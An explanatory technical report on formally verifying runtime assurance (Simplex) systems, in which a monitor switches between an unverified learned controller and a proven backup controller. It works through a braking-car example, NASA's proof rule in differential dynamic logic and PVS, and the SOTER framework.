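# Formal verification of switching between primary and backup controllers in runtime assurance systems

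## The parts of a runtime assurance system

Runtime assurance lets a control system use a component that nobody can prove safe. The component runs the machine while a simpler, proven controller could still take over in time to prevent an accident. A monitor checks this condition at intervals and switches to the simpler controller before it would be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, aircraft and spacecraft.

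A car driving straight at a wall at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) can illustrate the parts of a runtime assurance system. The primary controller is a neural network that works the pedals, and nobody has proved that it will stop the car in time. The backup controller only brakes fully, and its designers have proved that this slows the car by 5 metres per second every second until it stops. Twice a second, a small program reads the speed and the distance to the wall and chooses which controller will work the pedals until the next check.

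The plant is the physical system under control, here the car on its road. The neural network is the primary controller, the full brake is the backup controller, and the program that chooses between them is the decision module. The half-second is the decision period, the longest time between two checks. This period matters because at this speed the car covers ten metres in that time, and nothing corrects a bad command before the next check.

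The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes a design in which engineers certify the backup controller and the decision module in advance and leave the primary controller uncertified. The proof assumes nothing about the primary controller except stated bounds on its output. For the car, one such bound is that the engine can add at most 3 metres per second of speed every second. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

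The primary controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

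### Safe states and recoverable states

A state is the list of quantities that determine what the plant can do next. For the car, these are its speed and its gap to the wall. The safety requirement is that the gap never falls below zero, so a car that stops just touching the wall still counts as safe. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the requirement now.

When the car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, it is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Full braking from that speed takes 40 metres, so even if the backup controller takes over at once, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

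Switching therefore depends on a smaller set, the recoverable set, which contains the safe states from which the backup controller keeps the plant safe from then on. At 20 metres per second, it includes exactly the gaps of 40 metres or more. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the two sets differ because a physical system has inertia and cannot change its motion at once. The recoverable set leaves the backup controller enough time to act.

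*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set exactly for a plant that moves in discrete time steps. In this definition, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows state *s* after one step under command *a*, and β(*s*) is the command that the backup controller issues in state *s*. The recoverable set is the largest set *R* that contains no unsafe state and is such that *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) belongs to *R* whenever *s* does. A plant that starts in *R* therefore stays in *R* for as long as the backup controller is in control. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant.

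The recoverable set depends on the plant and the backup controller, not on the primary controller. With a gentler brake that slows the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so a gap of 45 metres is no longer recoverable. A backup that could also steer might keep the car safe at a gap of 30 metres. Hobbs and colleagues define the viability kernel as the largest set within which some allowed control law can keep the plant safe. The recoverable set of any actual backup lies inside this kernel and is often much smaller.

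The size of the recoverable set limits how long the primary controller may stay in control. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify overly conservative estimates of this set as the main restriction of Simplex designs, because they reduce performance by making the decision module switch to the backup in states that are still harmless.

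Terminology varies considerably between papers. Both groups led by Phan call the primary and backup controllers "advanced" and "baseline", Jäger and colleagues call them "high-performance" and "high-assurance", and other papers call the primary controller "complex" and the backup "safety" or "reversionary". Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues call the decision module the "switching logic" in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. Mehmood and colleagues call the members of the safe set "admissible states". The most confusing difference is in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, who call the safe set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for what this report calls the recoverable set.

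### Where the design came from

Simplex was originally designed for changing control software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a process improvement that had worked on a pilot plant, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had brought down the whole process.

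Engineers usually protected against faults by running copies of the software on several computers and taking the majority's output, which made upgrades even harder. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the rest outvote them, while upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version control the plant. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. They resolved it by letting the versions differ and judging a new one by whether the plant stayed within its constraints. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited the audience to put bugs of any kind into the control software while it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then examined the control problems that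 the technique raises and applied it to a chemical vapour deposition system of the kind semiconductor manufacturers use.

Lui Sha turned the technique into a general principle in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha also argued in the article that diversity alone does not make a system reliable. Foo's slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the model behind this claim, in which a program's failure rate rises with its complexity and falls with development effort. Splitting one budget among three versions then triples the failure rate of each. If a single program would have had a 90 per cent chance of running without failure,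 each of the three has about a 73 per cent chance, and a majority vote among them has about an 82 per cent chance, even on the generous assumption that they fail independently. On this model, the budget is better spent on one simple core.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Such a check is seldom possible for a physical plant, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. The decision module can instead examine the state to which the command would lead, and allow the command if the backup could still keep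 the plant safe from that state.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### Learned controllers

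Foo's slides already list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that Sha's design would allow on the high-performance side, and they have since become the main reason for using this scheme. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, produces controllers that perform well but that engineers can rarely verify. A mistake by such a controller in a vehicle can injure someone, whereas in the board games that first made these programs famous, the worst result is a lost game, as Phan and colleagues remark in their work on neural controllers.

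Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some progress in proving neural controllers safe directly, but judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Running several networks side by side does not solve the problem, because they may well fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. A backup that works on different principles is less likely to share the primary controller's faults.

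The latest candidates for primary controller are systems that incorporate foundation models, which are large, broadly trained networks such as language models and vision-language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) advises against trying to make such a model the trusted core of a machine. The paper presents a research agenda rather than a tested system. It proposes surrounding the learned controller with a Simplex layer during operation, so that a verified controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

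### Switching, blending and filtering

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, still travelling at 20 metres per second, and the primary controller commands full acceleration. Designers can build the system to intervene in three ways.

Switching replaces the primary controller's command entirely with the backup's. After half a second of full acceleration, the car would be travelling at 21.5 metres per second less than 40 metres from the wall, and it would need 46 metres to stop. The decision module therefore hands control to the backup controller, which brakes fully. The system is easy to analyse because only one controller acts at a time, but the intervention is stronger than necessary, and the car stops ten metres short of the wall. In the traditional form of Simplex, the backup controller then stays in charge permanently.

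Blending sends the plant a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. This makes the transition gentler, but the average is a third controller that neither original controller's proof covers. For example, an equal mix of full acceleration and full braking slows the car at only 1 m/s², so it needs 200 metres to stop. The designer can shift the weight towards the brake as the car nears the wall, but the proof must then cover every mixture along the way.

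Hobbs and colleagues describe a safety filter as a function that takes the state and the primary controller's desired command and returns a safe command as close as possible to the desired one, usually measured by the size of the difference between them. For the car at 50 metres, the nearest safe command is to hold the speed steady. That brings the car to 40 metres at the next check, where only full braking is safe. Hobbs and colleagues say recent filters make smooth, minimally invasive corrections, whereas Jäger and colleagues list two drawbacks of filters: chattering, which is rapid back-and-forth changes of command, and the need to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs.

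### What a proof about a physical system covers

A formal proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model of a car, whereas test drives show only what the car did on those drives. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems (2019)* presents differential dynamic logic, a logic for such proofs. In this logic, the formula [α]P means that every state the modelled system α can reach has the property P. The program KeYmaera X helps to construct the proofs and checks them.

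For the car, α would contain the equations of motion, the two controllers and the rule for choosing between them, and P would be the requirement that the gap is never negative. "Whatever the system does" covers every sequence of commands that the primary controller might issue within its bounds and every starting state that the proof allows. The restriction on starting states is substantial. Maderbacher and colleagues include it in their definition of a verified backup controller, whose guarantee holds only if the plant starts in a state from which that controller can still succeed.

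The proof also relies on the model's assumptions that the wall stands still, the sensors report the true gap and speed, the engine never exceeds its limit, and the brake always slows the car by the full 5 metres per second every second. Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the verified parts, and that the verified parts run on time. If an assumption fails, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the real car. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, treats one such case, in which physical damage changes how the plant responds, so a Simplex design made for the intact plant may no longer work.

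Engineers can move some of this uncertainty into the model. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a nondeterministic model, which allows a range of responses instead of a single value. If a wet road may reduce the car's braking to anything between 4 and 5 metres per second every second, the proof can cover the whole range. But the decision module must then always allow for the weakest braking, so it must reserve 50 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second, even on dry days.

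## Why separate proofs of the two controllers leave a gap

The backup controller's proof holds only if the plant starts in a recoverable state, which for the car means a gap of at least *v*²/10 metres at a speed of *v* metres per second. The proof does not cover how the car reaches such a state, because that depends on the primary controller and the decision module.

A decision module with a plausible but wrong rule can cause a crash even if the backup's proof is correct. Suppose the module switches to the backup only when the current state is no longer recoverable. A car is 45 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. It could still stop in 40 metres, so the module leaves the primary controller in charge, and the primary accelerates fully. At the next check, half a second later, the car is travelling at 21.5 metres per second and needs 46.2 metres to stop, but only 34.6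 metres remain. The backup then brakes as proved, and the car hits the wall at nearly 11 metres per second.

### What a proof of the backup omits

In their work on neural controllers, Phan and colleagues call a command unrecoverable if it would take the plant out of the recoverable set within one time step. The backup's guarantee is useful only if the decision module intercepts every such command. That depends on which commands the primary can issue and on the module's test, and the backup's proof covers neither.

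The delay before a switch matters just as much. If the decision module assumes the car may accelerate fully until the next check, the primary can keep control at 20 metres per second only if the gap is at least 56.6 metres. The car could travel 10.4 metres before the check and would then need 46.2 metres to stop from its higher speed. With a decision period of one second, the required gap rises to 74.4 metres, although the proof about braking is the same. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), worked through a similar braking example at NASA and discovered only while constructing the proof that they needed to limit the time between checks. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method for designing a separate backup for each sampling period.

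Many controllers also have an internal memory, such as a running total of past errors or the current stage of a manoeuvre. Suppose the car's backup builds up its braking over one second, starting from a stored value. If the backup takes over at 20 metres per second, the car stops in 40 metres when that value is at its maximum, but needs almost 50 when it is zero. The speed and the gap are the same in both cases, so a recoverable set defined by speed and gap alone would be wrong for this backup.

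*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes an unmanned aircraft's backup controller, which turns the aircraft towards the centre of its permitted airspace and then flies it straight. The controller uses the aircraft's position and velocity at handover to calculate how long to turn. If it used values left over from an earlier handover, it would stop turning at the wrong time. One precaution is to keep the idle controller running. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, does this by blocking the idle controller's output while the controller continues to update its memory. The idle controller's measurements stay current, but a running total of errors may grow while its commands have no effect.

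Control may also have to return to the primary, which then starts from a state the backup produced. The backup must be able to recover the plant again, whatever the primary does next. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that, besides the safety risk, a plant can oscillate when the module alternates between two controllers, even if each is stable on its own.

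A system can also stay safe without doing its job. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't take back a dose, so the backup turns the pump off. The test for a recoverable state covers only the lower limit on glucose. A backup that kept control permanently would pass this test, but the patient would receive no insulin, and glucose would eventually rise above the safe range.

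### Why the joint claims often go unproved

To prove how the pair behaves over a whole journey, engineers need some description of the primary, and they seldom have one that they can use in a proof. Desai and colleagues point out that the analysis would be more precise if it covered only what the primary actually does, but the primary would then no longer be a black box. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) also observe, in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, that new versions of learned controllers arrive too quickly for engineers to recertify the whole control loop each time.

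Early Simplex designs, such as that of Seto and colleagues, were used to upgrade software and did not need a theory of when to return control to the primary. According to Phan and colleagues, when the primary issued an unrecoverable command, the original design disabled it until someone re-enabled it by hand. This makes sense for a faulty upgrade, which engineers have to repair anyway, but is much less suitable for a learned controller that makes an occasional mistake on a long mission.

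Different teams often develop the two controllers. Desai and colleagues had a drone fly repeatedly between four points under a controller supplied with PX4, an autopilot developed outside their group. The controller is designed for speed and was usable for most of the mission, but in fast manoeuvres it overshot and sometimes flew the drone into obstacles. The supplier of such a controller does not know which backup a customer will pair with it, and the backup's designer may be unable to change the supplier's code, so both can easily leave the handover unverified.

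Published theorems also tend to assume that the system's state is known and that the system runs on time. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the plant, and add that reconstructing it from past measurements is error-prone. Desai and colleagues assume that trusted estimators supply the state within known bounds and that every component runs on schedule. Proofs need some assumptions of this kind, but these exclude errors, such as a wrong speed reading or a late check, that could make a real handover fail.

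Researchers were slow to study how to return control to the primary controller. In 2018, Desai and colleagues found that existing techniques offered no principled and safe way to switch back. A year later, Phan and colleagues still found relatively little work on the subject. They cited three papers, *SOTER* and two that mentioned the idea only briefly. The first framework by Slagel and colleagues, presented in June 2024, allowed the backup to run indefinitely and only sketched how to add a return.

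As of 2026, these statements are out of date on safety. Desai and colleagues gave conditions for a safe return to the primary controller in the same paper, Phan and colleagues proposed two return conditions, and Slagel and colleagues added a safety rule for the return later in 2024. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) treat the return as crucial for performance and want the decision module to consider how the plant and its surroundings may change before it switches back.

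Other joint claims still lack proofs. Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier drone design with several layers of backup came without a proof that the layered system was safe or stable.

### Safety by induction

There is a strong argument that safety requires no model of the primary. Suppose that at every check, the decision module gives the primary control only if no command within the primary's bounds could take the plant out of the recoverable set before the next check, and otherwise gives control to the backup. If the plant starts in the recoverable set, it is still there at the next check. The module's test ensures this when the primary is in control, and the definition of the recoverable set ensures it when the backup is. The same reasoning applies to every later check. Since every recoverable state is safe, the plant never becomes unsafe.

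The argument covers switches in both directions because each step depends on the present state, not on which controller was in charge before. Phan and colleagues therefore maintain that any condition for returning to the primary controller preserves safety, as long as it never allows a return in a state where the module would immediately have to switch back to the backup. Desai and colleagues proved a theorem of this type that treats the primary as a black box.

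Wan and colleagues extended the result to systems that can only estimate their state. Their upper limit on the probability of a safety violation holds for any primary, even a hostile one with access to the exact state of the plant, and even if someone replaces the primary during a run. The primary affects only how often the backup has to take over and whether the task succeeds.

This is a convincing argument that the pair can be safe even if engineers have not verified the learned primary. But the induction it relies on is a short joint proof, which combines the backup's recoverable set with the decision period, the bounds on the primary and the plant's response. The engineers of the car that crashed from 45 metres had a correct proof of the backup and lacked only this step.

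Besides the usual assumptions about timing, measurements and the plant's response, the conclusion requires that the recoverable set account for the backup's memory and that the primary be able to command the motors and brakes only through the module. To deal with physical damage, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) supplement the usual test of the state with a switching rule based on an uncertainty monitor.

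The test must be reliable for whatever the primary may submit. Wan and colleagues consider a statistical test that wrongly accepts a dangerous command 5 per cent of the time. Suppose every available command is dangerous, the primary can keep submitting commands until one passes, and the errors are independent. The probability that a dangerous command gets through is then 40 per cent within ten attempts and 92 per cent within fifty. They propose certifying a whole set of permitted commands at once, so it does not matter which one the primary picks.

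### Stability, progress and performance

A system can satisfy the induction argument and still behave badly. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 55 metres, and the decision module has the primary's bounds but not its next command. The gap is below the required 56.6 metres, so the backup brakes. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 17.5 metres per second with 45.6 metres left. The module now requires only 45.2 metres, so it returns control to the primary, which accelerates at its maximum rate. At the next check, the backup takes over again and stops the car 40 centimetres from the wall.

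Every one of these handovers was correct, and the car never left the recoverable set. But it braked, accelerated and braked again in little more than a second, and now it is stuck. Even from a standstill, half a second of full acceleration followed by full braking needs 60 centimetres of road, so the car fails the test at every check, even if the primary's next command would be to reverse.

Stability means that the plant settles down again after a disturbance. The induction requires only that the plant stays within a set, and a plant can oscillate inside that set forever without harm. Jäger and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call stability a necessary condition for safety, and their design does depend on a backup that stabilises the robot. Proving that the pair of controllers is stable requires some knowledge of the primary as well as the backup.

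The 2026 paper by Jäger and colleagues verifies that an energy-like function of the state always decreases within a certain region under the backup controller, but does not verify this for the primary. Their decision module returns control to the primary once the robot is well inside that region. The primary may then increase the function immediately, so the verification does not establish their claim that the system is stable under arbitrary switching, from which they conclude that the backup need not stay in charge for any minimum time. The module still protects safety by separately testing the primary's commands.

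Progress also requires a separate condition. Desai and colleagues require the backup to bring the plant, within a finite time, to a state in which the module can return control to the primary, though they note that their safety theorem does not use this requirement. The car's backup fails to meet it 40 centimetres from the wall. The later paper by Slagel and colleagues includes a rule for proving that at least one run regains the condition for primary control, which is weaker than proving that every run does. Even a guaranteed return would not ensure that the system finishes its task, because the primary might repeat the same mistake each time.

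Performance depends on how often the primary makes mistakes and how long each recovery takes. Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 journeys of a small rover through a field of obstacles. The module switched to the backup in 456 of them, and in those journeys the backup was in control for about 16 seconds on average. The safety argument would still hold if the backup had taken over on every journey, so engineers have to get such figures from tests or an analysis of the primary.

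## Stating and proving safety for the switched system

The argument that a plant stays safe from each check to the next is short enough to follow in words, but a theorem prover can verify it only after someone writes the two controllers, the decision module and the moving car as a single mathematical object. A hybrid program can represent them all because it combines discrete steps, such as the decision to brake, with differential equations that describe how speed and distance change continuously between those steps. In the formula [α]P of differential dynamic logic, α is a hybrid program.

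Slagel and colleagues at NASA wrote a general runtime assurance system as one hybrid program and proved a rule that reduces the proof of its safety to three smaller claims. Engineers can apply the rule to any plant for which they can prove those claims.

### The language of hybrid programs

The language has seven kinds of statement. In the examples, *d* is the distance to the wall in metres, *v* is the speed, *a* is the acceleration and *t* is a clock.

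| Statement | Meaning | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | x takes the value e at once | t := 0 restarts the clock |
| x := * | x takes an arbitrary value | a := * picks any acceleration |
| x′ = e & P | x changes at the rate e for any length of time, as long as P holds | v′ = −5 & v ≥ 0 brakes the car without rolling it backwards |
| ?P | the run continues only if P holds | ?(d ≥ 40) tests the gap |
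| α; β | α runs, then β | test the gap, then brake |
| α ∪ β | either α or β runs | accelerate or brake |
| α* | α repeats any finite number of times, possibly zero | check and drive, over and over |

One program has many runs because a flow may stop at any moment, a choice may go either way, and a loop may repeat any number of times. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Moscato and colleagues, 2023) defines each statement by the end states it can reach from each starting state. The formula [α]P then means that P is true at the end of every run of α.

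A run that fails a test drops out of the model. Tests can therefore express decisions, but a careless test can make a proof worthless. Adding ?(d ≥ 0) to the end of the car's program, for example, would drop every run that hits the wall, and the remaining runs would all be safe by definition.

Checking only the end of a run can also miss violations that occur during it. *A Temporal Differential Dynamic Logic Formal Embedding* (White, Titolo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that increases a number continuously and then rounds it down. Every completed run ends on a whole number, although the program passes through fractions. The paper formalises, in a theorem prover, an earlier extension of the logic whose operators for "always" and "eventually" cover such cases. The braking car does not need the extension because its motion in the model may end at any moment. The instant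 after a collision would therefore be the end of some run, and a proof about all end states covers it.

### NASA's formula

The whole system is the hybrid program

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

In this formula, α is the primary controller driving the plant, and β is the backup driving it. The primary may have control only while condition M holds, so the system switches when M fails. The symbol ¬ means "not", and m(α) is the primary under monitoring.

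The left half tests M and then runs the monitored primary. The right half tests that M is false and then runs the backup. The symbol ∪ normally allows either half to run, but here only one can pass its test, because M cannot be both true and false. The star repeats the whole process any number of times.

The function m adds the decision period τ. For the car, the monitored primary is

(?M; t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ τ))*

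Each repetition of the inner loop tests M, sets the clock to zero and lets the car move for at most time τ. The motion may stop sooner, so the proof also covers checks at irregular intervals, provided that none is longer than τ. If M is false at a check, the loop cannot continue, and the outer formula gives control to the backup.

The backup has no such clock. It can run for any length of time, whatever the value of M, and the formula never requires it to stop. If it does stop where M is true, the primary can take over again, and the safety claim covers those runs too.

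The neural network would supply the acceleration *a*. Slagel and colleagues leave *a* as an unnamed function and assume only a bound on its value, which makes the primary controller a black box. The exact definitions add two requirements. First, the function may depend only on quantities in the model. A network that remembers earlier camera images or adds random noise to its commands does not meet this requirement, because its output depends on more than speed and gap. Second, the differential equation must have a unique solution. Without one, the program's only run is one in which no time passes, and a proof about that run does not apply to the moving car.

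One remedy is to replace the function with a := *; ?(a ≤ A), which picks any acceleration up to the bound A and so allows for memory and noise. However, m inserts a test of M before each separate stretch of motion, so the model would assume a check every time the command changes. For the proof to apply, the real decision module would have to hold each command fixed until its next check.

### The proof rule

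The goal is to show that a safety property S holds at the end of every run, given some starting conditions Γ. In the notation of the rule, the sign ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The user also chooses a handover property G, which describes the states in which the backup can safely take over. The rule has three premises:

1. Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G)
2. S ⊢ [m(α)](S ∧ (M ∨ G))
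3. G ⊢ [β*]S

If all three hold, so does the conclusion, Γ ⊢ [((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*]S.

The first premise concerns the start. The plant must be safe, and either the primary may have control or the backup can take over.

The second premise, which concerns the primary, is that every monitored run from a state satisfying S must end with S still true and with either M or G true. If M has become false at a handover, G must therefore be true. Slagel and colleagues paraphrase this as requiring that the monitored primary always end in a state where the vehicle can recover. This premise includes the decision period and the bounds on the primary, which a proof of the backup alone leaves out.

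The third premise is that the backup, started from any state in which G holds, keeps S true for as long as it runs. An ordinary safety proof of the backup establishes this.

The obvious choice of S, that the gap is not negative, does not work. A car 5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second satisfies this S but needs 10 metres to stop. The second premise assumes only S, so it must hold for this state too. The monitored primary may repeat zero times, which leaves the state unchanged, so either M or G must already be true there. But M must be false, since the primary should not have control so close to the wall, and G must be false, since the backup would hit the wall and break the third premise. The second premise therefore fails, and the rule cannot prove anything with this S.

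The user can solve this by taking S to be the recoverable set. For a car that brakes at *B* metres per second squared, S is then the condition that *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) and *v* ≥ 0. The same condition can serve as G. It implies that the gap *d* is at least zero, so the original safety requirement follows directly.

### What PVS checks and what the user supplies

Slagel and colleagues work in Plaidypvs, which builds differential dynamic logic inside the Prototype Verification System (PVS), an interactive theorem prover. A person proposes each step of a proof, and PVS accepts only steps that its logic allows. KeYmaera X assumes the axioms of differential dynamic logic in a small trusted core. In Plaidypvs, each axiom and rule is instead proved as a theorem of PVS, starting from the definitions of the seven statements. These proofs required a good deal of mathematics about differential equations,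 including a theorem on when their solutions exist and are unique.

The runtime assurance rule is a theorem that PVS has checked for every choice of α, β, M, G, S and τ, so engineers with a new vehicle don't have to prove the induction again. They must supply the equations of motion, the bounds on the primary, the starting conditions, the decision period and the conditions M, G and S. They then prove the rule's three premises, and PVS checks those proofs too.

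Finding G is often the hardest part, and PVS does not do it. A formula from school physics is enough for the car, but most plants need numerical reachability analysis. A proof in PVS also doesn't show that the real brake achieves the figure in the model. If the user lets one of Plaidypvs's automated commands call MetiTarski, a separate prover for inequalities, the result also depends on that program, which Slagel and colleagues treat as an outside oracle.

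### The braking car, worked through

A proof for the car is easiest to follow in terms of spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*B*), which is the gap minus the car's stopping distance. The car is in the recoverable set when its spare distance is zero or more.

Under full braking, the spare distance stays constant because the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at *v* metres per second. In Plaidypvs, a rule for differential equations uses this fact to prove the third premise. The user shows that the condition holds at the start and that the rate of change cannot make it false, without solving the equations.

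Under the primary controller, the spare distance can shrink because the car gets closer to the wall and because any acceleration lengthens the distance it needs to stop. With acceleration of at most *A*, the spare distance shrinks by at most *v*(1 + *A*/*B*) metres per second. In one decision period the car covers at most *v*τ + *A*τ²/2 metres, so the spare distance shrinks by at most (1 + *A*/*B*) times that distance.

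M must therefore require at least this much spare distance at every check. Written as a condition on the gap, M is

*d* ≥ *v*τ + *A*τ²/2 + (*v* + *A*τ)²/(2*B*)

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop from its higher speed. This proves the second premise, because if M holds at a check, the car is recoverable at every moment up to the next one, and if M does not hold, the primary does not run in that interval. The first premise requires only that the car starts in the recoverable set.

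The formula gives the 56.6 metres found earlier for a car at 20 metres per second with an acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared and a half-second period. A slower car with a weaker engine might have *v* = 10 metres per second, *A* = 2 metres per second squared and *B* = 5 metres per second squared.

| Case | Distance before braking starts | Speed at that point | Stopping distance | Required gap |
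|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous checking | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| Check every 0.1 s | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | 11.41 m |
| Check every 0.5 s | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.10 m | 17.35 m |
| Check every 0.1 s, brake delay of 0.2 s | 3.09 m | 10.6 m/s | 11.24 m | 14.33 m |

A designer who ignores sampling would let the primary keep control at any gap above 10 metres. With checks every tenth of a second, the car could pass one check at just over 10 metres, accelerate, and hit the wall at about 3.8 metres per second. With checks every half-second, it could hit the wall at about 8.6 metres per second. At this speed, each extra hundredth of a second between checks adds about 14 centimetres to the gap the car needs to stop in time.

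The last row adds an actuator delay, the time between the command to brake and the first braking force. The figure is for the worst case, in which the engine keeps accelerating the car during the delay. If the engine cuts out immediately and only the brakes lag, 13.45 metres is enough. PVS would accept every step of a proof of the 11.41-metre rule, but if the designer then installs a brake with the full delay, the car can hit the wall at about 5.4 metres per second.

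The delay also has to become part of the state, tracked by a clock that starts at the brake command and is not reset when the backup repeats. G then has to leave room for the remaining delay. If the backup's program instead began with 0.2 seconds of unbraked motion, the proof would fail, because the third premise allows the backup to repeat any number of times, and in some runs it would keep restarting the delay and never brake.

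The same calculation works for manoeuvres other than braking. In one drone example by Slagel and colleagues, two aircraft fly towards each other, and the backup moves one of them sideways. They must stay more than *D* metres apart in at least one direction, forwards or sideways. With sideways acceleration *A*, the manoeuvre takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, and the aircraft approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed *V*. The primary may therefore keep control only while the aircraft are more than *D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)) metres apart, or once they have passed each other. For a required separation of 16 metres, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a top speed of 20 metres per second and a half-second sampling period, the threshold is 196 metres, of which sampling accounts for 20.

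### SOTER's conditions for one module

Desai and colleagues arrived at a similar theorem through software engineering. A SOTER program is a set of processes that run at fixed times and exchange messages. Each module consists of a primary controller, a backup controller and a decision module that the SOTER compiler generates. The theorem describes the plant by its reachable sets and does not require explicit differential equations.

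The safety of a module depends mainly on three conditions. The decision module must run once every Δ seconds, and both controllers must run at least that often. Both controllers must send their commands through the same outputs. From any state in the set that the paper calls φ_safe, the backup must keep the plant in that set forever. Two more conditions concern returning control to the primary.

The condition on the backup means that φ_safe must be the recoverable set, just as S must be in NASA's rule. Desai and colleagues apply this requirement loosely in their examples. For a module that protects a drone's battery, they define φ_safe as any charge above zero. Read literally, this set fails their own condition, because a drone high in the air with 1 per cent of its charge left can't land before the battery is empty. Their switching test compensates by reserving enough charge to land from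 the greatest height the drone can reach. If landing could take 15 per cent of the charge and the worst possible commands could use 2 per cent in the look-ahead time, the backup would take over below 17 per cent.

That look-ahead is twice the decision period. At each check, the decision module determines whether any sequence of commands could take the plant out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds, and switches to the backup if so. One period covers the wait until the next check, and the other covers the wait for the backup, which runs on its own schedule and may take up to Δ seconds after the switch to issue its first command.

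NASA's formula has no second wait, because the backup acts as soon as the test fails. For the car at 10 metres per second with a tenth of a second between checks, SOTER's test requires a gap of 12.86 metres, compared with 11.41 under NASA's formula. With half a second between checks, the gaps are 25.4 and 17.35 metres. SOTER needs the extra distance because its processes run without tight coordination, which has the same effect in the calculation as a brake delay of one full period.

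The theorem establishes an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout every run. Whenever the backup is in control, the plant is in φ_safe. Whenever the primary is in control, no commands could take the plant out of φ_safe within the next Δ seconds. Desai and colleagues prove this on paper by considering four cases for each check, since either controller may be in charge and the module may switch or not. Every module starts with its backup in control, so the invariant holds at the beginning if the plant starts in φ_safe. They do not specify how engineers should check the condition on the backup, but they used existing reachability tools to design the backup for their drone.

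Both theorems depend on the software running on time. Desai and colleagues simulated 104 hours of drone flights, covering about 1,500 kilometres, with ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee that a process runs on schedule. Backups took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the backup process had not run in time. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, since its timing condition was false in those runs, but they show how easily a working system can break that condition. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would have prevented the crashes.

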